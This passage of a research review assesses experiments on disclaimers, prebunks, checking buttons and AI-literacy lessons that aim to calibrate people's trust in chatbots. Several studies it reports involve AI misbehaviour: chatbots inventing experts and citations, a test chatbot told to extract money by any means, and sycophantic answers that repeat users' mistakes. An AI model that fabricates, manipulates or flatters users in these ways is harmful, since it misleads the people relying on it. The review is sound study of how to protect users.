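By 29 days, nearly half of the participants in the text and game experiments had dropped out, as had 60% in the last video experiment. Dropout was similar across groups, so it probably didn't create the differences between them. But the effects may last longer in people willing to complete three surveys than in the general public.

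### A chatbot that prebunks election rumours

Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tested whether a prebunk's effects would last through a US presidential election. Shortly before the 2024 vote, they assigned 5,432 registered voters to talk to a chatbot or read an article, both using material written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The prebunks addressed claims either that non-citizens were voting in large numbers or that voter rolls were full of dead and impossibly old people. The control groups got neutral material, for example on planning when and how to vote.

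Everyone then read two real articles that made the false claims and rated their agreement with the rumours from 0 to 10. One to three weeks later, after the election, 4,385 of them answered again.

The prebunk lowered agreement by 0.32 points at first and by 0.20 points at the follow-up, so about 63% of the effect remained. The confidence interval for the follow-up figure is wide, about 0.05 to 0.35, so the rate of decay is very uncertain. Participants had rated the rumours straight after the prebunk, which may have helped the lesson last. On the other topic, which participants had not discussed or read about, the prebunk lowered agreement by 0.48 points at first and by 0.44 at the follow-up.

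Trust in the national vote count followed a different pattern. The prebunk raised it by 0.16 points at first, but the 0.08-point gain measured later could be due to chance. The smaller gain may not mean that people forgot the prebunk, because Donald Trump won the election between the two measurements and Republicans became much more confident in the count. Linegar and colleagues estimate that this shift was several times as large as the prebunk's initial effect, so it could easily have hidden any remaining benefit. Chatbot studies could have the same problem if a new model or a widely reported failure changes everyone's trust between two surveys.

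Articles and chatbot conversations both lowered belief in the rumours at the follow-up, and neither was clearly better. The comparison is weak because the researchers assigned only about a tenth of participants to the article. The results rule out a large advantage for the chatbot but not a small one. Also, 31% of those assigned to a conversation barely used the chatbot, sending fewer than three messages.

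Among participants who engaged with their material, the initial effect was larger, at 0.46 points. By the follow-up it was 0.22, almost the same as for the whole sample. Extra engagement seems to have strengthened the effect only at first. An article is cheaper than a chatbot, and nothing here suggests that a chatbot would be worth the extra cost.

### Forgetting a warning or regaining trust

A warning can also lose its effect on someone who still remembers it. A user who reads that chatbots make up facts might check every answer for a week, find almost nothing wrong and stop checking. A reminder would help someone who had forgotten the warning, but this user has decided that it matters less than they thought.

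Some of that renewed trust is reasonable, because the chatbot is right most of the time. But users don't notice every error. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time and a user spots only half of its mistakes, it will look right about 95% of the time. The user may become more confident in that overestimate the longer they rely on their experience.

The closest evidence comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered 30 difficult questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for, so that it was either consistently right or consistently wrong.

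When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the accurate chatbot 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without this feedback, they didn't learn which chatbot to trust, and followed the accurate one 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%. People relied heavily on the chatbot from the start, rather than gradually coming to trust it, and became more cautious only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

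*When AI Persuades* (2026) found that people reported more trust after longer runs of correct explanations (ρ = 0.32, a moderate correlation). These results suggest two ways a warning could wear off. A run of correct answers may persuade users who can check them that the warning was exaggerated, while users who can't check may return to the high trust they started with.

This is an inference, because neither study warned people first. A direct test would warn some users, give them several weeks of mostly correct answers, and measure what they remember of the warning and how often they accept a wrong answer. If people remembered the warning but accepted as many errors as those who had never seen it, forgetting couldn't be the explanation.

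For people who use a chatbot every day, a general warning may wear off more because correct answers rebuild their trust than because they forget it. Someone told that chatbots are unreliable may stop believing it after a month of good recipes and correct spreadsheet formulas. A narrower warning, such as that chatbots invent legal citations, might last longer because those successes don't contradict it.

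## Warnings that chatbots make mistakes

ChatGPT carries a standing disclaimer: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Researchers have tested this line and much longer warnings about AI errors. The longer warnings usually lower people's trust in AI but do much less to stop them from believing a particular false claim.

### Discrediting AI as a source

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of inoculation against AI error. The researchers tried to discredit AI as a source before people read a misleading article written largely by ChatGPT. They ran two experiments with 1,223 US participants in total, and randomly assigned the participants in each to six groups of about 100.

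In the first experiment, the article argued for trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. Before reading it, one group read a 174-word inoculation passage on why AI is unreliable. The passage explained that AI learns from material people produced, so it can repeat their biases and mistakes, and that it can't tell true information from false. Another group saw ChatGPT's disclaimer after the article, and a control group read an unrelated piece about a retiring radio host.

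Participants then rated their agreement with seven statements about trickle-down economics on a scale from 0 to 10. They used the same scale for eight statements about trust, such as "I trust AI-generated content".

The second experiment used a new article with made-up experts and statistics, such as a "Professor Michael Roberts" whose research had supposedly found a 30% increase in innovation. The inoculation was longer, at 301 words, and warned that AI tools can invent statistics, quotes and studies and attach them to a fake expert. After the article, some participants also read a 77-word debunking. It said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and summarised the main criticisms of trickle-down economics.

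The table compares each message with no message. Spearing and colleagues report d for two of the results. The other figures are calculated from their test statistics, assuming about 100 people in each group.

| Message | Reduction in trust in AI (d) | Reduction in agreement with the article's claims (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer, first experiment | No clear effect | 0.07 (could be chance) |
| Inoculation, first experiment | 0.43 | 0.07 (could be chance) |
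| Inoculation, second experiment | 0.38 | 0.25 (could be chance) |
| Debunking, second experiment | No clear effect | 0.36 |
| Inoculation and debunking, second experiment | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The inoculation lowered trust both times, but its effect on what people believed about economics was smaller and never statistically significant. A study with groups of 100 can reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.4 or more, so a smaller effect could have been missed. Averaging the two results gives roughly d = 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.36. This average is within the range of 0.1 to 0.2 that the misinformation research suggests for a short message, so the inoculation may have helped a little.

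Debunking reduced the article's influence, but the difference between its effect (0.36) and that of inoculation (0.25) could easily be due to chance. Only the combination of the two brought people's views close to those of the control group. Spearing and colleagues say it eliminated the article's influence, but the article had raised agreement by about 0.85 standard deviations and the combination removed 0.65. The remaining 0.20 is too small to distinguish from chance, but it could be real.

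In both experiments, one group read the misleading article under a human name, Alex Kennedy, instead of ChatGPT's. The article influenced them about as much as it influenced those who saw ChatGPT's name, so labelling it as ChatGPT's didn't by itself make people noticeably more sceptical.

*Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation* describes a similar experiment with 400 people and a better result. The misleading article was about the dangers of nanoparticles in sunscreen. A passage on how AI can mislead reduced both trust in AI and belief in the article's claims, and adding an educational activity made both effects larger. Neither version fully removed the article's influence.

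None of these experiments tested how the warnings affect belief in accurate AI writing, so they can't show whether the warnings made participants more discerning or just more suspicious. Participants also read a finished article rather than talking to a chatbot, which could have answered their doubts.

### Why general doubt misses particular errors

In Spearing and colleagues' second experiment, the inoculation described the trick used in the article, which was to cite an invented expert. Readers who know that AI invents experts have a reason to look up Professor Roberts, but nothing in the article shows that the professor doesn't exist.

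A simple piece of probability shows why. The odds that an answer is wrong, once someone has read it, are:

odds before reading × (share of wrong answers that look like this / share of right answers that look like this)

A general warning changes only how likely a user thinks an answer is to be right before reading it. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 answers right, but a user thinks it gets 98 right. An ideal warning would correct the user's estimate to 90. If wrong answers look just like right ones, reading an answer doesn't change the odds, and each answer is still nine times as likely to be right as wrong. A sensible user who can't check the answers will therefore still accept all 100, including the 10 wrong ones, even though the warning has corrected their level of trust.

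If the user becomes suspicious enough to reject some answers anyway, they will reject about nine right answers for each wrong one, as described earlier.

People need some way to tell wrong answers from right ones, such as knowledge of the subject or the result of a check. The debunking gave readers this kind of information about trickle-down economics. Spearing and colleagues suggest that discrediting the source may help most when people know a moderate amount about the topic. Novices can't find the flaw even if they look, and experts would reject the claim even without a warning. People in between might be able to find the flaw but not look for it without a reason.

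They also suggest that participants may have thought the warning was irrelevant to them because they expected to notice any misinformation, or that the article may have fitted what participants already believed.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of experiments on AI errors, distinguishes scepticism from verification and reliance. A user may doubt an answer but not check it, or check it and miss the mistake. Suppose a warning makes half of users doubt a wrong answer, half of those check it, and half of the checks find the error. Then only one user in eight has evidence that the answer is wrong. Most of the reviewed studies measured reliance, and few measured whether people had become sceptical or tried to check, so when a warning fails, it is often unclear which step failed.

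### A detailed warning about health advice

Lower trust might still be useful if it helped people decide which questions to take to a chatbot. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, 2026) tested this for health questions with 500 US adults. A comparison group of 116 people saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chat window. The other 384 first went through a series of cards about the risks of language models.

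Each card named a risk and showed a bad answer to a health question, with an explanation of what was wrong. In one example, someone writes that they and their partner want to start a family, and the chatbot assumes the partner is a husband. Some participants saw cards about general AI risks, and others saw cards about risks specific to health. Some in each group also read about how language models work.

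Everyone then looked at the same five conversations, which covered diabetes, depressive feelings, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating. The replies came from ChatGPT. Afterwards, participants answered 11 questions about their trust in AI for health information and one about how confident they were in deciding when to use it.

Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 in the comparison group and 2.73 among people who had seen the cards (d = −0.45, 95% confidence interval −0.66 to −0.24). The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones (d = 0.26), even though both sets used health examples. Confidence hardly changed, at 3.97 without the cards and 3.85 with them (d = −0.14, which could be due to chance). Zhou and colleagues had predicted that it would rise.

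Participants' comments suggest why it didn't. Many wrote that they would be more careful and verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. Some dismissed the warning because it didn't match their experience. One pointed out that they paid $20 a month for ChatGPT, and another said they worried about the risks more for other people than for themselves.

The effects also depended on AI literacy, which the researchers measured with two questions about language models. In the comparison group, people who knew least about the technology trusted it most and felt most confident about when to use it. The cards lowered their trust more than other people's, which narrowed the gap. Only people with high AI literacy became more confident. Zhou and colleagues ran at least ten tests of this kind, so the result for trust (p = 0.033) could well be a fluke, though the result for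 confidence (p = 0.001) is less likely to be one.

Less confidence among people who know little about AI could be an improvement, since they may have been too sure of themselves before. The experiment can't show whether it was, because it didn't test whether anyone made better decisions. It also measured trust soon after people had read a series of AI failures, when they were most likely to report low trust.

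The cards made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot over a traditional web search for medical questions (d = −0.29) and for help living with a condition or impairment (d = −0.30). They made no clear difference for emotional companionship, the only use for which people preferred the chatbot with or without the cards. Warnings about factual mistakes may seem irrelevant to someone who wants company.

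The cards also took far more effort than anything in a normal chatbot app. The study lasted an average of 24 minutes, and participants who saw the cards had to rate each one and write about what they had read. The trust result is therefore weak evidence of what a single line of text can do.

### The cost in good advice

Whether a disclaimer improves decisions depends on how people respond to right answers as well as wrong ones. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) was an early study of both, with 400 participants and advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers prepared both good and bad advice in advance, so the model's age matters little for how people respond to the advice.

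Participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then saw the chatbot's advice and answered again, with a bonus for accuracy. The first group got plain advice, and the second got advice with a disclaimer about relying on it. The third saw the advice with the chatbot's uncertain words highlighted. The fourth got advice that only implied an answer, so people had to work it out.

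The interventions could reduce over-reliance, but they tended to make people follow less advice, both good and bad, so under-reliance rose. On the logic questions, only the disclaimer made people better at choosing between their own answer and the chatbot's. It brought no such improvement on the jars.

One possible reason is that people can reread a logic question and look for a flaw in the chatbot's reasoning, but they can't count beans hidden in the middle of a jar. This would fit the idea that doubt helps only when people can act on it. But each participant answered only two questions of each type, so the difference might come from those particular questions.

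Bo and colleagues also found that in some cases people's confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they had chosen well. This is another reason not to judge a warning by how confident people feel afterwards.

The researchers also deliberately included plenty of bad advice, so the trade-off would be worse with a chatbot that is usually right.

Other evidence on general disclaimers is also discouraging. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions they reviewed. In one of the experiments, Kıyak and colleagues gave medical students diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. Students who saw the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its advice about as often as students who saw no warning.

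Blanchard and colleagues see more promise in telling people where a system tends to fail. Cabrera and colleagues studied three kinds of task and found that descriptions of an AI system's typical failures helped people catch its errors and rely on it more appropriately.

Warning people about specific kinds of errors may help more than a general warning when they have limited time for checking. Suppose 20 of a chatbot's 100 answers include a legal citation, and these 20 contain 8 of its 10 errors. A user warned about citations can check those 20 answers and find 8 errors. A user who has heard only that chatbots make mistakes, and checks 20 answers at random, will find about 2. The first user also has no reason to doubt the other 80 answers more than before. But a specific warning can become outdated when a new model makes different kinds of errors, and the evidence that such warnings work is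 still limited.

### A button for checking the answer

A chatbot can also give users a tool for checking its answers. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested such a tool in 2026 with 477 US adults, who thought they were trying out a new AI health assistant. The assistant gave everyone false health information. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) quotes Liao's example of a claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

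The researchers varied how conversational the assistant was. In the chattier version it greeted people, made small talk, remembered details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if typing. They also divided participants into four groups by the checking tool on offer:

- no tool;
- a visual cue only, with no working check;
- a button that people had to click to continue;
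- a button that they could click or ignore.

People found the false information more credible when the assistant was chattier. They were less likely to see the chattier version as cold, mechanical and incapable of human judgement, and the less people saw it this way, the more they trusted it. They didn't see it as more accurate or objective. A warning about accuracy doesn't address whether the assistant seems cold or mechanical, so it may do little to counter a friendly style.

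The cue made almost no difference on its own. McVerry describes it as a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, which would make it another error disclaimer that failed. Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, describes it as a non-functioning check button. If so, the result shows only that seeing a checking tool doesn't help people who can't use it.

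People who did check rated the information as much less credible and trusted the assistant less. Those who chose to check may already have been more doubtful, so the group that had to click is a fairer test of the tool. A check addresses a particular claim, like the debunking in Spearing and colleagues' experiment.

An optional button for checking answers only helps people who click it. According to Век, half of the participants who had the button did so (61 of 122). The share would probably be lower in everyday use, because participants submitted just one question and knew they were testing a new product, whereas a regular user might see dozens of answers a day. As with a general warning, users may also decide after a run of correct answers that checking isn't worth the trouble.

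Making every check compulsory would solve this but would also slow people down on answers that don't matter much. As a compromise, the tool could require a check only for the riskiest answers, such as those about medicines or legal citations. The experiment can't show how such a tool would affect trust in accurate advice, because all the advice it tested was false.

Making answers easier to check might also help. Blanchard and colleagues report that people rely less on wrong answers when the chatbot cites its sources, probably because sources make checking quicker. When the chatbot only explains its answer, people can become more likely to accept it, right or wrong.

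## Teaching people how language models work

People who read a disclaimer learn that a chatbot makes mistakes, but an explanation of how the chatbot works also teaches them why. Someone who understands that a language model writes by predicting likely words might guess where it goes wrong, such as in exact dates or legal citations, and check those instead of doubting every answer. But people might also conclude that a chatbot is never worth listening to because it guesses words.

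### A four-minute text

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short written lesson on 36 students in their final year of high school in Estonia. All of them read a brief introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths, and 19 of them also read that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word. In "The dog is ___", for example, "furry" is a likely word and "bottle" is not.

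The lesson also covered how to write a good prompt and where ChatGPT goes wrong, including in simple maths and logic. One screenshot showed ChatGPT describing an Estonian statesman as an Olympic wrestler. The lesson ended by advising readers to ask the same question several times, ask for the reasoning, and verify facts elsewhere. It added an average of 3.4 minutes of reading.

The students then worked on eight puzzles for 7th and 8th graders from the Kangaroo maths contest. With each puzzle they saw a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. They could use ChatGPT's answer or choose from four others.

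| | Lesson | No lesson | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 48.7% | 55.9% | −0.25 (could be chance) |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 36.8% | 19.1% | 0.78 |

On the signal detection scale used for news headlines, these rates mean that the lesson group had lower discernment than the group without the lesson (0.37 versus 0.73) and higher suspicion (−0.15 versus −0.51). The lesson group resembles the readers who took Course B in the earlier example.

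A general increase in suspicion of ChatGPT would fit these results well. Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson had this effect, because it should then have made students reject more wrong answers too. The lesson group did reject more wrong answers, by about 7 percentage points, but the trial was too small to show whether that difference was real. With 19 students in one group and 17 in the other, it could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.9 or more. Judging by the test statistics, the true change in over-reliance could be anything from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 13.

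The rise in under-reliance is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 33 points. Part of it may have come about because the researchers excluded five students who read the lesson in under 30 seconds, which probably left the lesson group more careful than the control group. Across the whole sample, students who took longer to decide rejected more wrong answers and more right ones.

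Students who took the lesson reported feeling better informed than the control group about how ChatGPT works (d = 0.70) and how to use it wisely (d = 0.76). They didn't feel noticeably better informed about its limitations, perhaps because they already knew about them.

The puzzles gave them little chance to use what they had learned. They saw only a screenshot, so they couldn't ask ChatGPT again or rephrase the question. Rejecting a wrong answer also rarely helped them find the right one. Across both groups, students rejected wrong answers 69 times and then found the right answer 22 times (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On a puzzle about two inaccurate clocks, 17 of the 18 students who rejected ChatGPT's wrong answer chose another wrong one.

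Earlier lessons had better results. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. In a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, people relied less on bad advice after reading a short text explaining that AI performs worse on unfamiliar kinds of data. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust a chatbot they know differently from the simulated systems used in earlier experiments. Their own trial had only 36 students, too few to settle whether such lessons work.

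### What under-reliance costs as models improve

Half of the advice in the Estonian trial was wrong, which is far more than most chatbot users meet. The same lesson would do more harm with a better chatbot. Count a decision as right if the student accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. The share of right decisions is then:

accuracy × share of right answers accepted + (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers rejected

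Students who had the lesson rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers than students who hadn't (51.3% compared with 44.1%), but they also accepted fewer of its right answers (63.2% compared with 80.9%). When half the answers are right, students with the lesson make the correct decision 57.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for students without it. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time and students behaved the same way, those figures would be 62.0% and 77.2%.

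Accepting a wrong answer may be worse than rejecting a right one. The last column of the table shows how many times worse it would have to be for the lesson to be worth giving.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Right decisions without the lesson | Right decisions with the lesson | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.5% | 57.2% | 2.5 |
| 75% | 71.7% | 60.2% | 7.4 |
| 90% | 77.2% | 62.0% | 22 |
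| 98% | 80.1% | 62.9% | 121 |

If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, the lesson helps only when the chatbot is right less than about 29% of the time. Accepting a wrong answer could plausibly be 22 times as bad when the question is about drug doses, because a wrong dose could kill someone, while rejecting a right answer may only lead to a call to a pharmacist. That ratio is much less plausible for recipes or spreadsheet formulas.

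The possible benefit also shrinks as models become more accurate. If a lesson reduced over-reliance by the same 7 points without changing under-reliance, it would raise the share of right decisions by 3.6 points with a model that is 50% accurate, but by only 0.7 points with one that is 90% accurate.

These figures illustrate the trade-off, but they aren't a forecast. Because the interval for under-reliance is wide, the loss at 90% accuracy could be anywhere from about 1 to 29 points. People's behaviour would probably change too. Jones and colleagues found that feedback made participants follow an accurate chatbot more often, so users who saw a chatbot get nine answers in ten right might soon reject fewer of them.

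The trial also made rejecting a right answer more harmful than usual. The researchers removed ChatGPT's answer from the later options, so students who rejected a right answer were certain to get the puzzle wrong. In ordinary use, they might have worked it out themselves. If they had done so 32% of the time, as they did after rejecting wrong answers, the share of correct final answers at 90% accuracy would fall from about 80% to 69%, a smaller loss than in the table but still a large one.

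The right amount of doubt also depends on the model. In *Evaluating Visual Mathematics in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), a benchmark based on Kangaroo contests, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini stood out for consistent accuracy, while other models often used rules of thumb or guessed. The Estonian students saw answers from GPT-4o, and newer models make far fewer mistakes on school maths. A lesson full of an old model's failures could make people too suspicious of newer ones. Puppart and Aru recommend that future lessons also describe the tasks on which a chatbot is reliable and does better than people.

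### A video about machines

A larger experiment, reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025), had a more encouraging result. The researchers made three videos, each under five minutes long. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described what they are good for, and the third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own. All three included the same short account of how models learn from data.

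In the first study, 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or none. They then rated how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. People who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. The machine and tool videos didn't change these ratings, but they affected how much people trusted the models' answers and how they felt about the models.

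Nine months later, a second study of 604 people also tested how they used a model's answers to look up facts. Those who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers.

This is closer to discernment than the Estonian result, because the video reduced reliance on answers with a visible fault. But a careful reader can spot a contradiction without knowing the subject. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people responded more to whether a model's answers were consistent than to whether they were correct. The machine video may have made people read more closely, which would do little to help them catch plausible errors.

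For anyone designing a lesson, the companion video shows that a few facts about training don't protect people from a message that presents the chatbot as a friend. Its viewers heard the same account of how models learn from data as viewers of the other videos, but they still came away believing more strongly that the models had minds.

### A two-hour workshop

For *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop at a French middle school for pupils in grades 8 and 9, usually aged 13 to 15. The pupils learned how language models generate text, why the answers can be wrong or incomplete, and why a fluent answer still needs checking. Small groups were then given a task and a draft prompt, and predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer. They tried it, judged the result and improved the prompt if necessary.

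Two days later, 76 trained pupils and 40 untrained ones each worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half the prompts contained the details the chatbot needed, and half left out something important, so the answer was likely to be vague or incomplete. The pupils didn't know this. They could use the suggested prompt or write their own, then judge the chatbot's answer, ask follow-up questions and write a final answer in their own words. The problems were on paper so that nobody could paste them into the chatbot.

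| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score for final answers, out of 20 | 11.38 | 10.29 |

The two groups differed greatly in follow-up questions (d = 0.80) but less in final scores (d of about 0.30). Both groups scored little more than half marks, even with a chatbot's help.

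Trained pupils also did better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. All pupils were more likely to call an answer correct if it came from a complete prompt, and training widened this difference (interaction odds ratio 2.52). This measure is indirect because the researchers didn't collect the conversations, to protect the pupils' privacy, and so couldn't compare each judgement with the chatbot's answer. They relied instead on separate checks showing that complete prompts usually produced good answers and incomplete ones usually poor answers.

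It's less clear that training helped pupils tell good prompts from bad ones. Trained pupils rejected more of both kinds than untrained pupils did. The gap was bigger for incomplete prompts, but it may have been bigger only by chance. The difference in discernment, 0.53 among trained pupils and 0.28 among the rest, could also be due to chance.

Even so, the trained pupils' doubts seem to have hurt their results less. Untrained pupils' answers scored about 4.3 points lower when they replaced a complete prompt with their own than when they accepted one, while trained pupils' answers scored about 1.6 points higher. The pupils chose which prompts to replace, so the comparison isn't a fair test of rewriting. But it fits the idea that suspicion does less harm when people know what to do next, which the Estonian students mostly didn't.

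The design rules out fewer alternative explanations than a randomised trial would. The researchers assigned whole classes to the workshop by timetable and had no earlier measure of the pupils' ability in science. If one of the trained classes was already better at science, that could explain a difference of 1.09 points. The statistical tests also treated pupils in the same class as independent of each other, although they shared teachers and lessons. This makes a chance difference between classes look more reliable than it is.

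Absences could also have affected the results. Another 27 pupils, roughly a quarter of those trained, took the workshop but missed the test. Untrained pupils had only one session to attend, so none could drop out between sessions. If weaker or less interested pupils were more likely to be absent, the trained group's average would have risen even if the workshop had no effect.

The gap in follow-up questions is harder to explain away because it's much bigger than the gap in scores, and asking such questions is close to what the pupils had practised. It's also encouraging that the gap was there after two days. Capewell and colleagues' inoculation video had no effect by then without practice, but the workshop included plenty of practice.

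The pupils mostly had to deal with answers that were too general, and asking for more detail is a good response to those. But it may not catch a falsehood, because a chatbot that has confidently invented a fact might only invent more when asked a follow-up question. Clerc and colleagues didn't set out to teach pupils to check facts against other sources or to notice sycophancy.

The experiment gives another reason not to judge lessons by questionnaires. Pupils' answers to questions about chatbots, such as whether they knew ChatGPT's limits, were almost uncorrelated with their scores on the science problems (r = 0.01).

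### Playing the part of a language model

Fan, Ge and colleagues (*Train Yourself as an LLM*, 2026) built LLMimic, a game in which the player takes the role of a language model. The game takes about 15 minutes and has nine tasks, three for each stage of training.

In pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, players see the start of a sentence and several possible next words with their probabilities, and choose the best one. A good choice lowers their "loss", a score for how wrong the model's predictions are. Players then fill in a blank, which shows how a model picks up stereotypes, such as the idea that nurses are women. In the third task, they continue a film scene that contains manipulative dialogue.

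In fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In the game, players first copy the style of an example that explains a concept. They then see an example suggesting that New York was once the US capital, and have to name the capital. Answering New York earns a better score, because the model's task is to match its examples, even misleading ones. In the third task, players write a persuasive message about losing weight that appeals to logic and expert authority.

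The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that people prefer. Players see which of two answers ranks higher and earn a reward for choosing it. They learn to refuse a harmful request, then to use emotional appeals, and finally to tailor a persuasive message to a particular person.

After each new idea, players read a short summary, and they can put questions to an AI tutor at any point. Fan and colleagues randomly assigned US adults either to play the game or to watch an 11-minute video about the history of AI. Each of the 274 people in the final sample then talked to a chatbot in one of three scenarios, where they had an imaginary budget:

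- a charity appeal, in which the chatbot asked for a donation to Save the Children;
- a manipulative request, in which the chatbot had instructions to get money out of the person by any means;
- a hotel booking, in which the chatbot promoted a "Featured" hotel.

The table shows the share of people who gave money or chose a hotel the chatbot was promoting. The odds ratios are adjusted for participants' backgrounds, such as education and experience with AI.

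| Scenario | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after LLMimic | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity appeal | 75.9% of 54 | 69.2% of 52 | 0.63 |
| Manipulative request | 32.4% of 34 | 26.2% of 42 | 0.68 |
| Hotel booking | 60.0% of 45 | 44.7% of 47 | 0.52 |
| All three | 59.4% of 133 | 48.2% of 141 | 0.58 |

Playing the game reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. Odds are the number of people persuaded divided by the number not persuaded. They were 79 to 54, or 1.46, in the video group and 68 to 73, or 0.93, in the game group. The share of people persuaded fell by only about a fifth, or 11 percentage points.

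The result is only just statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the overall odds ratio is 0.35 to 0.96, where 1 would mean no effect. Without the adjustment for people's backgrounds, the ratio is 0.64 and the interval is about 0.39 to 1.03. None of the three scenarios shows a significant effect on its own, though the estimated effects are all in the same direction.

The charity appeal is the best test of whether the game taught discernment or general suspicion. If people had learned to recognise manipulation, they should have resisted the manipulative chatbot without becoming less responsive to honest appeals. Instead, the share who paid fell by about 6 percentage points for the manipulative request and 7 for the charity. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this looks like general resistance, which could also weaken useful persuasion, such as encouragement to exercise.

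The amounts people gave look more encouraging. Among those who donated to the charity, players of the game gave an average of $71.81, compared with $62.54 in the video group. Among those who paid the manipulative chatbot, players gave $43.18, compared with $60.82 in the video group. When people who gave nothing are included, the charity received about the same per person from players ($49.71) as from the video group ($47.48), but the manipulative chatbot received less from players ($11.31, compared with $19.68).

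Discernment would produce that pattern, but only 11 people in each group paid the manipulative chatbot, so the differences in amounts could easily be due to chance. Participants also knew the money was imaginary. People may be more generous with an imaginary $100, and a stranger's request for it is less of a threat.

Fan and colleagues see another sign of discernment in the hotel scenario, where players rated the chatbot as more truthful and socially responsible than the video group did. The questions don't quite match these labels. For truthfulness, people rated whether they had enough information to make a decision. For social responsibility, they rated their attitude to using AI for persuasion in general, and players were more favourable (5.11 out of 7, compared with 4.07). It isn't obvious that a lesson in resisting persuasion should make people like AI persuasion more.

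Fan and colleagues used a mediation test to check whether the game worked by changing people's AI literacy or their trust in AI. If literacy explains the effect, the game must raise literacy, and people with higher literacy must be harder to persuade. Multiplying the strengths of these two links gives the part of the effect that passes through literacy.

The game raised literacy (a standardised effect of 0.271), but literacy had almost no relationship with being persuaded (−0.036). Literacy therefore accounted for only about −0.01 of the total effect of −0.138. Trust explained even less. It fell by similar amounts in both groups, perhaps because the history video also discussed the limits of AI.

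The literacy scale asked people to rate themselves on statements such as "I know the most important concepts of the topic 'AI'". It didn't test their knowledge, so this result doesn't show that knowledge is useless. Players rated their ability to explain how AI is trained much higher than the video group rated theirs. Their ratings weren't noticeably higher on the two statements closest to the trial's purpose, about noticing AI's influence and preventing it. They may have learned something useful that the scale missed.

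The effect may instead have come from the lessons about persuasion. Four of the nine tasks deal with manipulation or persuasion, so the game is partly a warning about tactics, and the trial can't separate the effect of that warning from the effect of explaining training. The game was also compared with a video, and playing a game may hold people's attention better. Participants encountered the chatbot soon after the lesson, so it's unknown how long any protection lasts.

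### Prompting against sycophancy

Lessons can also try to change what the chatbot writes by teaching people to ask better questions. The Estonian text did this briefly. It explained that asking whether a piece of writing is good nudges ChatGPT towards "Yes", and suggested asking for an evaluation instead.

In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tested a fuller version with 60 adults who had little experience with chatbots. Participants ranked items by importance in four imaginary survival situations, two before the training and two after. Each time, they made their own ranking, discussed it with GPT-4o and then submitted a final one. The researchers compared the rankings with experts' rankings.

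All 60 participants watched a short AI literacy video that also mentioned sycophancy. In a second video, 28 of them got five general tips on writing clear prompts. The other 32 learned to watch for a chatbot agreeing with them and got five tips for preventing it, including leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt, asking for criticism and requesting evidence.

The problem these tips address was clearly present. People who began with worse rankings got worse advice, and the more of their mistakes the chatbot repeated, the worse their final rankings were. Koyuturk and colleagues point out that models tend to reuse what is already in the conversation, so the chatbot may have repeated wrong items simply because users had mentioned them, not to please them.

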